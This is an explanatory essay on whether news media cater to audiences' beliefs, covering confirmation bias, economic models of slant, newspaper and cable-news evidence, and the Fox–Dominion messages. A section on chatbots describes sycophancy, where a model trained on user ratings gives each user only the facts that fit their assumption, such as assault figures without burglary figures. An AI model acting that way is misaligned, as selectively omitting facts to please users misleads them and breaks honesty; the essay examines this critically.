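# Do media already tell people what they want to hear, and could AI make this stronger?

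## What does it mean to tell people what they want to hear?

Catering means shaping information to fit what an audience already believes or wishes were true. Economists mostly use the word for newspapers and television. Media slant is a consistent lean in what an outlet reports, omits or emphasises. Shleifer (2015), in *Matthew Gentzkow, Winner of the 2014 Clark Medal*, a survey of Gentzkow's work on the media, separates two possible sources of slant. It can be supply-side, coming from owners, journalists or governments, or demand-side, when an outlet leans the way its audience does in order to keep or enlarge that audience. The companies behind social media feeds and AI chatbots also gain when users like what they get, which raises the question of whether they cater too.

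In an invented example, the police in a middle-sized city publish yearly figures showing that burglary fell by 12 percent, assault rose by 9 percent, and car theft barely changed. One resident has felt for years that the city is getting worse, while her neighbour thinks fears about crime are exaggerated. An article that leads with assault and leaves out burglary will suit her, and one that does the reverse will suit him, even if every sentence in both articles is true.

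News coverage sometimes includes only some of the relevant facts. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress nonpartisan estimates of bills' costs and effects, reported that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) points out that the Boston Herald ran an article on 26 February that gave only the jobs figure, and another on 2 March that gave both. Emphasis can have a similar effect. In November 2013, while the US government was rushing to repair its health insurance website, the Washington Post ran the headline "HealthCare.gov will meet deadline for fixes, White House Officials say", and on the same day the Wall Street Journal ran "Health Site Is Improving But Likely to Miss Saturday Deadline".

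An omission does not prove catering, though. The Herald also ran an article on a Republican health care plan that gave the number of people who would go without insurance but left out the federal budget savings, an omission that suits Democrats. A paper whose omissions sometimes favor one party and sometimes the other may just have writers in a hurry. To call an omission catering, we have to show that it follows the audience's views.

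That requirement also separates catering from propaganda, selective exposure and ordinary relevance. Propaganda starts from the speaker's own view. A publisher who wants voters to fear crime will lead with assaults whoever is reading, and will push harder if readers begin to doubt, whereas a publisher who caters would change the story. The two front pages may be identical as long as readers agree with the owner, so a single page is seldom enough to tell propaganda from catering. Selective exposure is the audience's own tendency to choose information that agrees with them. A gloomy resident who reads only the gloomier of two newspapers is selecting, even if neither editor considered what she wanted. Ordinary relevance concerns the topic and leaves the conclusion open. A farmer gets farm news because he has a use for it, including the news that wheat prices are about to drop. The paper would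 be catering if it printed the hopeful price forecasts and held back the bad ones.

### Three claims in a chain

The complaint that media tell people what they want to hear combines three claims: people prefer agreeable information, suppliers notice and respond, and people's beliefs change or harden as a result. Each claim can be true while the next is false. A town's readers might want one-sided crime coverage, but its only editor might ignore their tastes. Another editor might cater to readers who are already so sure that the coverage has no effect on their beliefs.

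Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. To show a preference, researchers have to offer people agreeable and disagreeable items of similar quality and record which they choose. Audience figures are weaker evidence, partly because people may think the like-minded source is more accurate, and economic models of slant disagree about whether they do. To show that suppliers respond, researchers need to find content that changes with the audience while the facts and the owner stay the same. Two newspapers with the same owner in cities with different politics make a good comparison.

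Belief change is the hardest to establish. Shleifer gives the standard puzzle: Fox News might persuade people to vote Republican, or Republicans might choose to watch Fox News. To separate these effects, researchers need cases where something other than viewers' taste determines what they see, such as random assignment in an experiment, or a channel that reaches some towns before others for unrelated reasons. They also have to measure hardening separately, because a person can keep the same opinion and become more confident in it.

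### Why agreement appeals

Psychologists explain the preference with two overlapping ideas. The first is confirmation bias, which Nickerson (1998) defines in *Confirmation Bias* as looking for and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, expects or has guessed. Unlike a defence lawyer, who knowingly builds a one-sided case, someone with confirmation bias usually thinks she is just looking at the evidence.

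People show this bias even when they have no stake in the answer. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, people saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule behind them by proposing further triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers" and then tried only triplets that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12. If the real rule was any three numbers of increasing size, all of these triplets fitted it too, so they never learned that their guess was too narrow.

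Motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach, does involve a stake. *The case for motivated reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes an important limit on it, which is that people can do this only as far as they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. The resident who wants to be right about her city needs a statistic, an incident or an expert to support her view. *The marketplace of rationalizations* (Williams, 2023) builds an economic argument on that limit. It argues that where many people want similar beliefs, others will compete to supply the justifications in return for money or social standing. The paper is theoretical, using political media as an illustration and presenting no measurements, but it explains why catering so often takes the form of facts and arguments even though bare reassurance would be easier to produce.

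*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), notes two other limits. People may give up a favoured view once the evidence against it becomes overwhelming, and some comfortable beliefs quickly have bad consequences in everyday life. For example, a man who wrongly thinks he is a gifted athlete will learn that he isn't when he runs his first race.

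The same review describes a problem with much of the evidence on this subject. People mostly already believe the things they want to be true. Suppose the resident accepts the assault figure at once but looks for flaws in the burglary figure. She may be protecting a view she is attached to, but she may also be sensibly checking a surprising number against everything else she has reason to think. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the two. Participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some knowing its results and some not. Both their wishes and their existing beliefs influenced their judgments. An editor who caters to readers doesn't need to know which is at work, because the same article satisfies both.

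### How strong the preference is

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín et al., 2009) pooled 91 studies of selective exposure with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, participants state an opinion or make a decision, then choose which of several articles to read based on their titles or summaries. Half of the articles support the participant's position and half oppose it.

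On average, people favored the agreeable articles by a little over a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36), which Hart and colleagues call moderate. That equals odds of 1.92 to 1, so with one article on each side, about two choices in three would go to the agreeable one. Dolores Albarracín, a co-author, told the University of Illinois news bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

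The preference was stronger for politics (0.46) and for religion and values (0.48) than for business decisions (0.20). It was also stronger among people with low confidence in their position (0.45) than among people with high confidence (0.23). This makes sense if the preference is partly defensive, because someone who can answer an objection has less reason to avoid hearing it. The preference disappeared when the articles on offer came from poor sources.

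People preferred the opposing information in one situation, when it was more useful for a task in the session (d = −0.39). Usually, these participants expected to debate the issue and wanted to know what the other side would say. This result comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis, so its exact size deserves little weight, but the direction is plausible. Albarracín compared this to a buyer who loves a house but still has it inspected, and a patient who likes her surgeon but may still get a second opinion.

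The data only partly support those parallels. Having a personal stake in the outcome did not by itself weaken people's preference for information that agreed with them. People turned to unwelcome information when it was more useful than agreeable information for a task they had to do. Someone reading about city crime over breakfast rarely has such a task.

These numbers may not carry over to the news. University students made up 84 percent of the groups, 86 percent of the groups took part in laboratories, and the median publication year was 1981. Picking from a short list of titles is also very different from scrolling for an evening. But the average was the same in field studies as in laboratory ones, and the few samples that went beyond students showed a stronger preference (0.66), so the setting did not obviously inflate the result.

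Offering people a balanced menu in the laboratory removes the influence of their everyday surroundings. Outside it, the people in their families, towns and workplaces already tend to share their views, so agreeable information reaches them whether they look for it or not. Psychologists call this de facto selective exposure. People can therefore end up with a one-sided news diet even if they have very little preference for agreeable news.

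Chopra and colleagues tested the preference more recently with a real newspaper. They told Biden and Trump voters about one of the two Herald articles on the minimum wage, either the one with a single figure or the one with both, and then offered them a weekly newsletter of the paper's economic policy coverage. A second experiment did the same with the health care articles. Voters in both camps who learned of the omission expected the newsletter to be less accurate.

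Voters' response depended on which side the omission favoured. Among Biden voters, sign-ups fell by 8.6 percentage points, from 18.1 percent, when the missing figure made the paper look right-wing. When it made the paper look left-wing, sign-ups fell by 2.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Among Trump voters, sign-ups fell by 5.2 points, from 19.1 percent, when the omission favoured the left, and barely changed when it favoured the right. Voters tolerated a bias towards their own side, but slant did not detectably raise demand in either group. Chopra and colleagues estimate that voters give accuracy and confirmation about equal weight in their choice, which suggests a weaker preference for confirmation than the phrase "what they want to hear" implies.

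### Who does the selecting

In the invented city, an editor at a partisan newspaper reads the crime report, puts assault on the front page, and moves burglary to the ninth paragraph or cuts it. Every subscriber gets the same page. Both the editor's choice of facts and the resident's choice of newspaper are fairly easy to see, because the resident knows which paper she bought and her neighbour can buy the other one and compare.

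On a social media feed, a recommendation system decides what the resident sees first. The software scores each post or video in a large pool for a particular user and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. In engagement ranking, the score reflects the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply or keep watching. She might see the assault figure in an angry post from someone two streets away, while a cheerful post about burglary sits too far down for her to find.

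Other users wrote the posts, engineers decided what the score should reward, and the resident's own past clicks supplied much of the data, but no editor chose what to show her. The software can work without any record of her opinion about crime. If she lingers on alarming posts, they will score well. That doesn't necessarily mean she agrees with them, because people also stop to read things that infuriate them.

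A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, so it can write replies to questions. Companies train these models further to produce answers that people rate highly, which is one reason the models tend to agree with users. The resident types, "Why is crime getting so much worse here?" Her question assumes that crime is getting much worse. The chatbot can explain the rise in assaults clearly and with correct figures, but never mention burglary. When her neighbour asks the same chatbot whether the crime panic is overblown, he gets an answer about burglary.

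People already steer search engines in this way when they type "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", which would return a fairer sample. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a search engine can only filter existing pages, while a language model generates content on demand. They treat sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the evidence warrants, as a bias in which data the user sees. On that view, sycophancy resembles the Herald's missing figure, except that the omission can differ for each user.

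The chatbot could just as well answer that assault rose and burglary fell. The resident can also ask what the answer left out, which she can't do with a front page. But her neighbour has no copy of her conversation to compare with his own.

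## Why would competing news outlets slant toward their readers' beliefs?

If one newspaper leaves out a relevant fact, a rival can print it and win over readers who want the whole story. Economists long expected competition to improve news in this way. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) showed that it may not if readers also enjoy news that confirms their beliefs. The paper uses a mathematical model that assumes readers have this preference and derives what a profit-maximizing newspaper would print. The model can explain why newspapers would slant toward their readers' beliefs, but it can't show that they do.

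### The slant that suits one kind of reader

In the model, a newspaper receives some data about the world, such as the police figures, which the model treats as a single number, d. This is what the paper knows, and it may differ from the truth because data contain errors. The paper adds a slant, s, which can be positive or negative, and prints n = d + s. The reader already holds a belief, b. Her satisfaction with the paper is

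U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here ū is the value of having any news at all and P is the price. The weight χ (chi) measures how much the reader dislikes slant, which makes her spend time and effort working out what really happened. φ (phi) measures how much she dislikes contradiction. Slant and contradiction are both squared, so doubling either one makes it four times as annoying.

The slant that suits her best makes the two annoyances together, χs² + φ(d + s − b)², as small as possible. At that point a little more slant would add as much to one as it took away from the other. In calculus terms, the derivative with respect to s is zero: 2χs + 2φ(d + s − b) = 0. Solving for s gives

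s = φ(b − d)/(χ + φ)

The paper therefore closes a fixed fraction, φ/(χ + φ), of the gap between the data and the reader's belief.

Suppose that 0 means crime did not change, higher numbers mean it rose, the data give 2, and a reader believes the figure is 10. If she dislikes slant three times as much as contradiction (χ = 3, φ = 1), the slant that annoys her least is 1 × 8/4 = 2, so the paper prints 4. Her total annoyance is then 48, compared with 64 if the paper printed 2 and 192 if it printed 10. If the weights are reversed (χ = 1, φ = 3), the best slant is 3 × 8/4 = 6 and the paper prints 8. A reader who doesn't mind contradiction (φ = 0) gets no slant.

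Even a reader whose beliefs are right on average gets slanted news, because any surprise contradicts what she expected. A paper can cater to her simply by making the news sound less surprising than it was. If she expects 0, the data show 4, and she cares equally about accuracy and about having her beliefs confirmed, the paper reports 2.

### What a second newspaper changes

If all the readers in a town share a belief, a single newspaper gives them the slant they like best, because it can then charge them the most. A second newspaper gives them the same slant. Accuracy would not win readers over, because it would annoy them more (64 instead of 48 in the first example). The papers can compete only on price, which falls to zero in the model because printing costs nothing. Readers get cheaper news with the same slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect coverage to be neither accurate nor varied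 on topics where readers often agree, such as foreign countries and crime.

When readers disagree, a single newspaper leans towards the middle of their beliefs to keep as many of them as possible, but two competing newspapers move apart. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006) explains this with two newspaper sellers on a beach. If both stand in the centre, they can compete only on price, but at opposite ends each can charge more because the people nearby don't want a long walk. In the model, the walk represents the discomfort of reading a paper one disagrees with.

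The two papers may slant their news towards positions more extreme than any reader's beliefs. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and both weights equal 1. One paper then slants towards −1.5 and the other towards 1.5. If the data come to 0.4, they print −0.55 and 0.95, although even a reader whose belief is 1 would most like to read 0.7. A paper that moves outwards loses some readers near the middle, but a price cut by either paper would then attract fewer of the other's readers, so both can charge more. Up to 1.5, a paper gains more from the higher price than it loses from having fewer readers. Inferring an audience's views from its newspaper's slant is therefore risky, because the paper may be more extreme than its readers.

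That result holds only under certain conditions. A single owner of both papers would have no price war to avoid, and would keep their slants within the range of readers' beliefs. If beliefs are very widely spread, even competing papers move back towards the centre, because people in the middle would otherwise stop buying. The result also depends on papers competing for what readers pay. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reports that American newspapers took an estimated $49 billion from advertisers and $11 billion from readers in 2005, the year the model appeared. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a survey of such models, describes one by Gabszewicz, Laussel and Sonnac in which selling readers' attention to advertisers moves papers' slants back closer together. Reader payments overtook advertising in 2020, so the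 price argument may fit today's subscription newspapers better than those of 2005.

The simpler prediction, that outlets will split a divided audience between them, has other support. In a model that Gentzkow and colleagues use, outlets charge nothing and still adopt different slants, because a slanted outlet attracts people who would otherwise follow no news. American cable television seems to fit the prediction. Williams recounts that Fox News set out in the 1990s to attract conservatives, and that MSNBC responded in 2006 by giving up centrist content for a liberal slant. But he thinks a more polarized audience drove much of the change, so competition may explain only part of it.

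### The reader of all outlets

Mullainathan and Shleifer also imagine a "conscientious reader" who reads everything. They assume that newspapers slant by leaving out facts, never by inventing them. In the invented city, the gloomy newspaper prints the assault figure and leaves out the burglary figure, while the cheerful one does the opposite. Each is more slanted than a lone newspaper trying to please everyone would be, but someone who reads both gets all the facts.

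Someone who reads both papers benefits because the city's readers disagree. If the whole city were gloomy, both papers would leave out burglary, and she would learn nothing from buying the second. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that variety in readers' beliefs matters more for accuracy than competition itself. They give the example of Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. Left-wing outlets found information that might excuse the president and right-wing outlets found information that might condemn him, so a person who followed both could put together a fairly complete account.

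In practice she would usually recover less than that. Each paper may print only some of the facts the other omits, so reading both would remove only part of the slant. She also has to put up with a newspaper that contradicts her, which the model's ordinary readers avoid. In the model, readers like her are too rare to influence what either paper prints.

### When readers want only the truth

Outlets may slant toward their readers' beliefs even when readers don't enjoy having those beliefs confirmed. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro assume that readers want accurate news but can't easily tell which outlets provide it. A report that fits what a reader already thinks seems more likely to be right, which makes the outlet look more reliable. Shleifer later called this assumption subtler than the one in his own model, and perhaps more plausible. He cites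 a survey in which nearly 30 percent of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with fewer than 15 percent of liberals.

An example based on Gentzkow and colleagues' simplified version of the model shows how this leads to slant. In it, readers think there is a 70 percent chance that crime rose and a 30 percent chance that it fell. They also think half of all outlets are reliable, meaning that they always find out the truth and print it. The other half are ordinary, with evidence that is right 75 percent of the time.

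Suppose every ordinary outlet printed what its evidence showed. Readers would expect a reliable outlet to print "rose" 70 percent of the time and an ordinary one to print it 60 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.75 for when crime rose and the evidence was right, plus 0.3 × 0.25 for when crime fell and the evidence was wrong). By Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, an outlet that printed "rose" would have a 54 percent chance of being reliable (0.7/1.3), and one that printed "fell" would have a 43 percent chance (0.3/0.7). An ordinary outlet with evidence that crime fell would therefore look more reliable if it printed "rose".

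The outlets can't all do this every time, because then only reliable outlets would ever print "fell", and printing it would be proof of quality. The temptation disappears once ordinary outlets print "rose" exactly as often as readers expect a reliable one to. They get from 60 to 70 percent by suppressing a quarter of their findings that crime fell. If p is the readers' belief that crime rose and π is the accuracy of ordinary outlets' evidence, the general formula for the share they suppress is

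(2p − 1)(1 − π)/[p(1 − π) + π(1 − p)]

If readers were 90 percent sure that crime rose, ordinary outlets would suppress two thirds of their findings to the contrary. If readers were 70 percent sure and the evidence was right 95 percent of the time, these outlets would suppress only about 6 percent of such findings.

Now suppose that an independent survey of crime victims always settles the question before readers judge the outlet. An outlet that printed the wrong answer must be ordinary, while one that printed the right answer has a 57 percent chance of being reliable, assuming that ordinary outlets are honest. An ordinary outlet that started with the readers' beliefs and found evidence that crime fell would put the chance of a fall at 56 percent. Printing "fell" would give it an average reputation of 32 percent, compared with 25 percent for printing "rose", so it does best by being honest.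 In the full model, slant shrinks as such feedback becomes more likely and vanishes when feedback is certain. Gentzkow and colleagues think this helps explain why news about sport, weather and election results, where the truth soon comes out, is less slanted than news about topics such as the effect of government spending on the economy.

This slant leaves readers worse off, and sometimes the outlets too. When reliable outlets are rare enough, the ordinary ones would make more money if something forced them all to be honest, because more people would want their news. An outlet can't get this benefit by promising honesty on its own, because readers can't check whether it keeps the promise.

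The two models predict opposite effects from adding a news outlet. If reputation drives the slant, a second outlet lets readers check the first, much as the victim survey did. If a taste for agreement drives it, a second outlet may lead the first to slant more. The disagreement came up over a study of opinion polls from nine Muslim countries, in which Gentzkow and Shapiro seemed to favour bringing more Western news to the Arab world. Mullainathan and Shleifer warned that the new channels would mostly attract people who already sympathised with them, and that al-Jazeera might respond by becoming more extreme. Capozza and colleagues conclude that the effect of competition depends on whether audiences value accuracy and can verify it.

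### Selling reasons

In both models, a newspaper supplies reports that match readers' beliefs more or less closely, whereas in the market Williams describes, it supplies justifications for those beliefs. For example, a resident who is pessimistic about crime and sees that burglary has fallen will want an argument that the police miscount burglaries.

Making good arguments of this kind takes skill, and Williams compares the people who do it to defence lawyers, some of whom are much better than others. Audiences reward the good ones with subscriptions and with attention they can sell to advertisers. Audiences also reward them with admiration, which helps explain why so many people write political posts for free. Readers can't use a reason they know is false, so the people supplying these arguments have to look like honest reporters, and they often do best by being selective with true facts.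 Some also teach their audience to distrust anyone who might correct them. Williams cites the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who called government, academia, science and the media "the Four Corners of Deceit".

Williams therefore criticises Mullainathan and Shleifer's model for treating all of a reader's beliefs alike, although people would give up many of their beliefs without a struggle. Republican voters, for example, largely accepted their party's new positions on trade under Donald Trump, while right-wing media went on supplying reasons to fear the Democrats. On this view, an outlet has to cater only to the beliefs its audience cares about. Williams also objects that the model leaves out how demand for reasons grows when a belief is threatened. This is only partly fair, because slant in the model does grow with the gap between the data and the belief, even though the reader's dislike of contradiction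 stays the same.

Williams calls for mathematical versions of his argument, and Eliaz and Spiegler (2026) built a related model in *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)*. In it, media outlets supply information and narratives, meaning accounts of what causes what, and choose both to make people feel good about what they expect to happen. The most engaging selection includes false narratives, and it can divide people's beliefs and choices without passing on any information.

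### How well the assumptions hold up

Besides enjoying agreement or trusting like-minded outlets more, readers may also find their advice more useful. Gentzkow and colleagues trace this third reason for choosing such outlets to the political scientist Randall Calvert. Suppose a voter who leans conservative wants brief advice on a candidate. An endorsement of the liberal might change her mind if it came from a conservative paper but not from a liberal one, so the conservative paper is more useful to her even if she gets no pleasure from agreement.

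Williams thinks that trust can't be the whole explanation. He cites experiments by Frimer and colleagues in which partisans would pay to avoid the other side's arguments, which is odd if they only want the truth. But a person who expects those arguments to be worthless might still pay a little to save time. Williams also cites work by Nyhan and colleagues in which people accepted a fact-checker's correction of a claim that favoured their party but supported the party just as much afterwards. Perhaps the claim had only been an excuse for their support, but it may also have been one small reason among many. The newsletter experiment by Chopra, Haaland and Roth suggests that people have both motives, since voters in it gave accuracy and confirmation about equal weight.

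The models also differ over whether readers notice slant. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers know roughly how much pleasure each paper gives them and choose accordingly. Taken literally, this means a reader could undo the slant. If she knew that her paper always closed a quarter of the gap between the data and her belief of 10, she could work back from a printed 4 to the original 2. Few people know their newspaper that well, and those who take the 4 at face value will be misled. In Daniel Stone's model, readers instead think of themselves as unbiased, conclude that reporters who share their politics must be unbiased too, and so ask for slant without realising it. The main results of *The Market for News* don't depend on readers noticing slant, because they still hold if the harm from slanting falls on the newspaper, for example through damage to its reputation.

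Mullainathan and Shleifer leave out owners and journalists with political aims, and they don't model how reading changes anyone's beliefs. They also assume each newspaper slants everything it prints by a single rule. But Capozza and colleagues report a study of hard news from the 100 most-visited American outlets in 2019, in which differences between outlets accounted for only about a third of the variation in slant between articles. The rest was variation among articles from the same outlet, so someone who reads only some of a paper's articles may get a different slant from the paper's average. Generative AI makes it practical to rewrite an article for each person, and even a conscientious reader can't compare versions that only other people have seen.

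## Do newspapers and television follow their audiences, and do they change beliefs?

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant*, tested whether newspapers slant toward their readers' beliefs. They measured the slant of 433 American dailies using the same method and compared each paper's slant with what its readers believed. Together, these papers had about three quarters of the country's daily circulation.

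### Counting partisan phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro started with speeches in Congress, because each speaker's party is known. Politicians choose some phrases for their effect. Conservative opponents of the federal tax on a dead person's assets call it the "death tax", which sounds as if it applies to everybody, rather than the "estate tax", which sounds as if it applies only to the wealthy. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

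A computer program counted the two- and three-word phrases in that year's speeches and dropped those that newspapers almost never print or print all the time. It then ranked the rest with a chi-squared statistic, which measures how unevenly the two parties used a phrase and gives little weight to a phrase used only once. The 1,000 highest-ranked phrases became the standard for comparison. They included "tax relief" and "war on terror," which Republicans used more, and "tax breaks" and "war in Iraq," which Democrats used more.

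The next step turns phrases into a score. Each member of Congress, c, has a known position, y, which is George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state. For each phrase, p, Gentzkow and Shapiro fitted a straight line

f(p,c) = a(p) + b(p) × y(c)

where f is the phrase's share of all the member's uses of the 1,000 phrases. The slope b is positive for "death tax" and negative for "estate tax". For a newspaper, n, the shares are known but the position isn't, so they solved for the position that fits the paper's phrases best:

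y(n) = Σ b(p)[f(p,n) − a(p)] / Σ b(p)²

Suppose the list had only two phrases, "death tax" and "estate tax", and a member of Congress whose district gave Bush a share y of the vote chose "death tax" in a fraction 0.1 + 0.8y of cases. A newspaper that chose "death tax" 42 percent of the time would score 0.4, because it would use the phrase as often as a member whose district gave Bush 40 percent of the vote.

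The score compares newspapers with politicians and with one another, and doesn't measure accuracy. It also includes some material that isn't news reporting. Gentzkow and Shapiro left out opinion pieces where they could, and when they checked seven phrases by hand, 71 percent of the uses came from the papers' own news stories. The scores correlated moderately (0.40) with ratings that readers had given some of the papers on a website.

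### What readers wanted and what they got

To estimate demand, Gentzkow and Shapiro used the circulation of 290 newspapers by postal district and the share of local political donations that went to Republicans. Within the same metropolitan area, newspapers with more right-wing language sold relatively better in more Republican districts, as did those with more left-wing language in more Democratic ones. As in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, they assumed that a reader's satisfaction falls with the square of a gap, in this case between the newspaper's slant and the slant she likes best.

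They used this to calculate the most profitable slant for each newspaper, treating it as the only paper in its market, which was nearly true for most. The average profit-maximising score was 0.460, and the average actual score was 0.473. Moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant would cost a typical paper about 18 percent of its profit before fixed costs, although the margin of error is wide. If liberal journalists or conservative owners had made newspapers as a whole more liberal or conservative than their readers wanted, the two averages should have been much further apart.

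Slant also varied with the local audience. Where Bush's vote share was 10 points higher, the local paper's slant score was 0.015 higher, a little over a third of a standard deviation. Readers' politics explained nearly 20 percent of the variation in measured slant. Among papers in the same state, readers' politics explained 22 percent and ownership 4 percent, and the estimate for ownership was consistent with zero. Papers with the same owner had similar slants mainly because chains tend to buy papers in neighbouring places with similar politics. When one company owned papers in towns with different politics, the papers' slants differed too.

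This pattern might have other causes. The papers might have shaped their readers' politics. Newspapers are unlikely to affect how often people go to church, so Gentzkow and Shapiro repeated the analysis using only the part of local politics predicted by church attendance between 1972 and 1998. The result was about the same. Local reporters might also share their neighbours' views. But articles from the papers' Washington bureaus, whose staff mostly live in Washington, followed the politics of readers back home about as closely as the rest of the paper did. This check is weaker because few papers have such a bureau.

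Most of the other 80 percent of the variation is probably measurement error rather than the influence of owners, editors and advertisers. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied their method to members of Congress, whose positions they already knew, it correctly captured only 37 percent of the variation. If the method is equally noisy for newspapers, 63 percent of the measured differences between papers are noise, and readers' politics explain about half of the real differences. The other half is unexplained, and could reflect editors' habits, local events, or readers' tastes that a vote share doesn't capture.

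An average over a year's coverage can also hide an owner's influence on particular subjects. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a study by Gilens and Hertzman, which found that newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably when their parent companies stood to gain from it. Few readers have strong feelings about telecommunications law, so an owner risks little by slanting that coverage.

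### When a station changes hands

Local television offers a better test of owners' influence, because a station can get a new owner while its audience stays the same. Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the three largest owners of American local stations, has a conservative reputation and requires its stations to include centrally produced segments in their news. In September 2017 it bought the stations of a smaller company, Bonten Media Group. Earlier research cited in *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026) compared these stations with rivals in the same cities before and after the sale. The new Sinclair stations raised national politics' share of their coverage by about three percentage points, or a quarter of its usual level, mostly by reducing coverage of local politics. Their language also moved to the right by about one standard deviation.

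Viewer demand doesn't seem to explain this change. The best estimate is that the stations' audiences fell slightly, though the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. But politics may not have been Sinclair's only motive. Running one national segment in dozens of cities is cheaper than sending reporters to council meetings. The stations also gave more time to the scandals around President Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have had reason to avoid.

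Martin and colleagues then looked at the purchases of all three large owners. Mentions of local places fell by around 10 percent after Sinclair bought a station, rose by a similar amount after Nexstar bought one, and didn't clearly change after Gray bought one. Audience demand alone is hard to square with such different choices by three companies in the same business. Viewers hardly reacted to any of the purchases, and for Sinclair, the data rule out a fall in news ratings of more than about 2.7 percent. An owner whose viewers stay despite such changes has room to follow its own politics or cut its costs. People may be slower to leave a local newscast than a newspaper because they also watch it for the weather, the sport and a familiar presenter.

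The evidence on national cable news is harder to interpret. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) estimates which political position would have won each channel the most viewing. For Fox News, that position was much closer to the centre than its actual one. By 2008, a more centrist Fox would have been watched for about 95 minutes a week per person instead of about 60. Its owner may have given up profit for political influence, but catering to a devoted minority could also have been more profitable than attracting the largest possible audience. In 2015, Fox News got 64 percent of its revenue from fees that cable companies paid to carry it, and a cable company may pay more for a distinctive channel than for a third centrist one.

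Cable slant also reached local newspapers that Fox did not own. *Media Slant is Contagious* (Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues, 2022) measured the language of 718 papers between 2005 and 2008 with a method similar to Gentzkow and Shapiro's. Where Fox viewing was one standard deviation higher for reasons unrelated to local politics, newspapers' language was about half a standard deviation more Republican. That is roughly a quarter of the gap between Fox and its liberal rival MSNBC at the time. The size of the effect is uncertain, and one alternative way to score the articles gave a smaller and less reliable effect.

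Widmer and colleagues think Fox probably persuaded some readers, and their newspapers then followed them, rather than Fox influencing the newspapers directly. The newspapers' language did not shift detectably until several years after Fox arrived, when the channel's effect on votes had grown, and it shifted most in the counties where votes had moved most. Even stories about schools and hospitals changed, and local papers could not have copied those from a national channel. But journalists and owners watch television too, and the data can't fully separate the effect of their changed views from that of their readers'.

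### What Fox News wrote about its viewers

A lawsuit against Fox News produced unusually direct evidence of why a news outlet chose its stories, which statistics of this kind can't reveal. On election night in November 2020, Fox was the first network to project that Joe Biden would win Arizona. Many of its viewers were furious, and some turned to Newsmax, a smaller conservative channel that was more willing to say Donald Trump had won. In the following weeks, guests and some hosts on Fox said or suggested that Dominion Voting Systems' machines had been used to rig the election. Dominion sued in 2021 for $1.6 billion, and its lawyers obtained the internal messages of Fox's hosts and executives.

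The messages in the court filings show that Fox's staff worried about losing their audience. Soon after the election, the host Tucker Carlson asked his producer whether the executives understood how much trust the channel had lost with its viewers, and wrote that "an alternative like newsmax could be devastating to us". When the Fox reporter Jacqui Heinrich tweeted a correction of one of Trump's claims about Dominion, Carlson told two other hosts, "Please get her fired", and complained that the company's share price was down. After a Fox presenter fact-checked some of Trump's claims on air in early December, Suzanne Scott, the chief executive of Fox News, wrote to a colleague, "The audience is furious and we are just feeding them material."

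Several of these people did not believe the story themselves. Carlson wrote to the host Laura Ingraham that Sidney Powell, a lawyer promoting the claims on Fox, was lying. He added, "Our viewers are good people and they believe it." Carlson did tell his audience that Powell had failed to produce evidence, and viewers complained about that too. Rupert Murdoch, the chairman of Fox's parent company, testified that some hosts had endorsed the false claims and that he could have stopped the guests who made them from appearing but had not.

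Fox argued that a president's allegations were news whether or not they were true, and that Dominion had taken quotations out of context. In March 2023 the Delaware judge, Eric Davis, ruled that the statements about Dominion were false. He left it to a jury to decide whether Fox had known this or recklessly ignored it. On 18 April, with the jury already chosen, Fox agreed to pay Dominion $787.5 million. Fox acknowledged the judge's finding that certain claims were false, but because it settled, no jury ruled on what it had known.

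The private disbelief helps to separate catering from propaganda. An owner who believed the fraud story would have spread it even without the fear of losing viewers to Newsmax. The case shows that a large news company can see losing viewers as a reason to stop correcting them, but it can't show how often this happens. Dominion's lawyers chose which messages to highlight, the messages came from a few exceptional weeks, and most newsrooms never have to hand over theirs to a court. The case also doesn't show how much the broadcasts changed viewers' beliefs, since the messages describe an audience that was already convinced.

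### Fox News as a natural experiment

Some of the best evidence on persuasion also comes from the spread of Fox News. The channel started in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times, partly because of when they signed contracts and how many channels their equipment could carry. As a result, neighbouring towns with similar politics could differ in whether residents were able to watch it. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how 9,256 towns voted in 1996 and 2000. By 2000, a fifth of the towns had Fox on cable.

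The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with Fox than in the towns without it. Voting trends in the two groups had not differed before Fox existed, which makes it less likely that the channel was simply added in towns that were already becoming more conservative. The Republican vote for the Senate also rose, by 0.7 points, although Fox barely covered most of those races. This suggests a general shift towards the party, not just one candidate.

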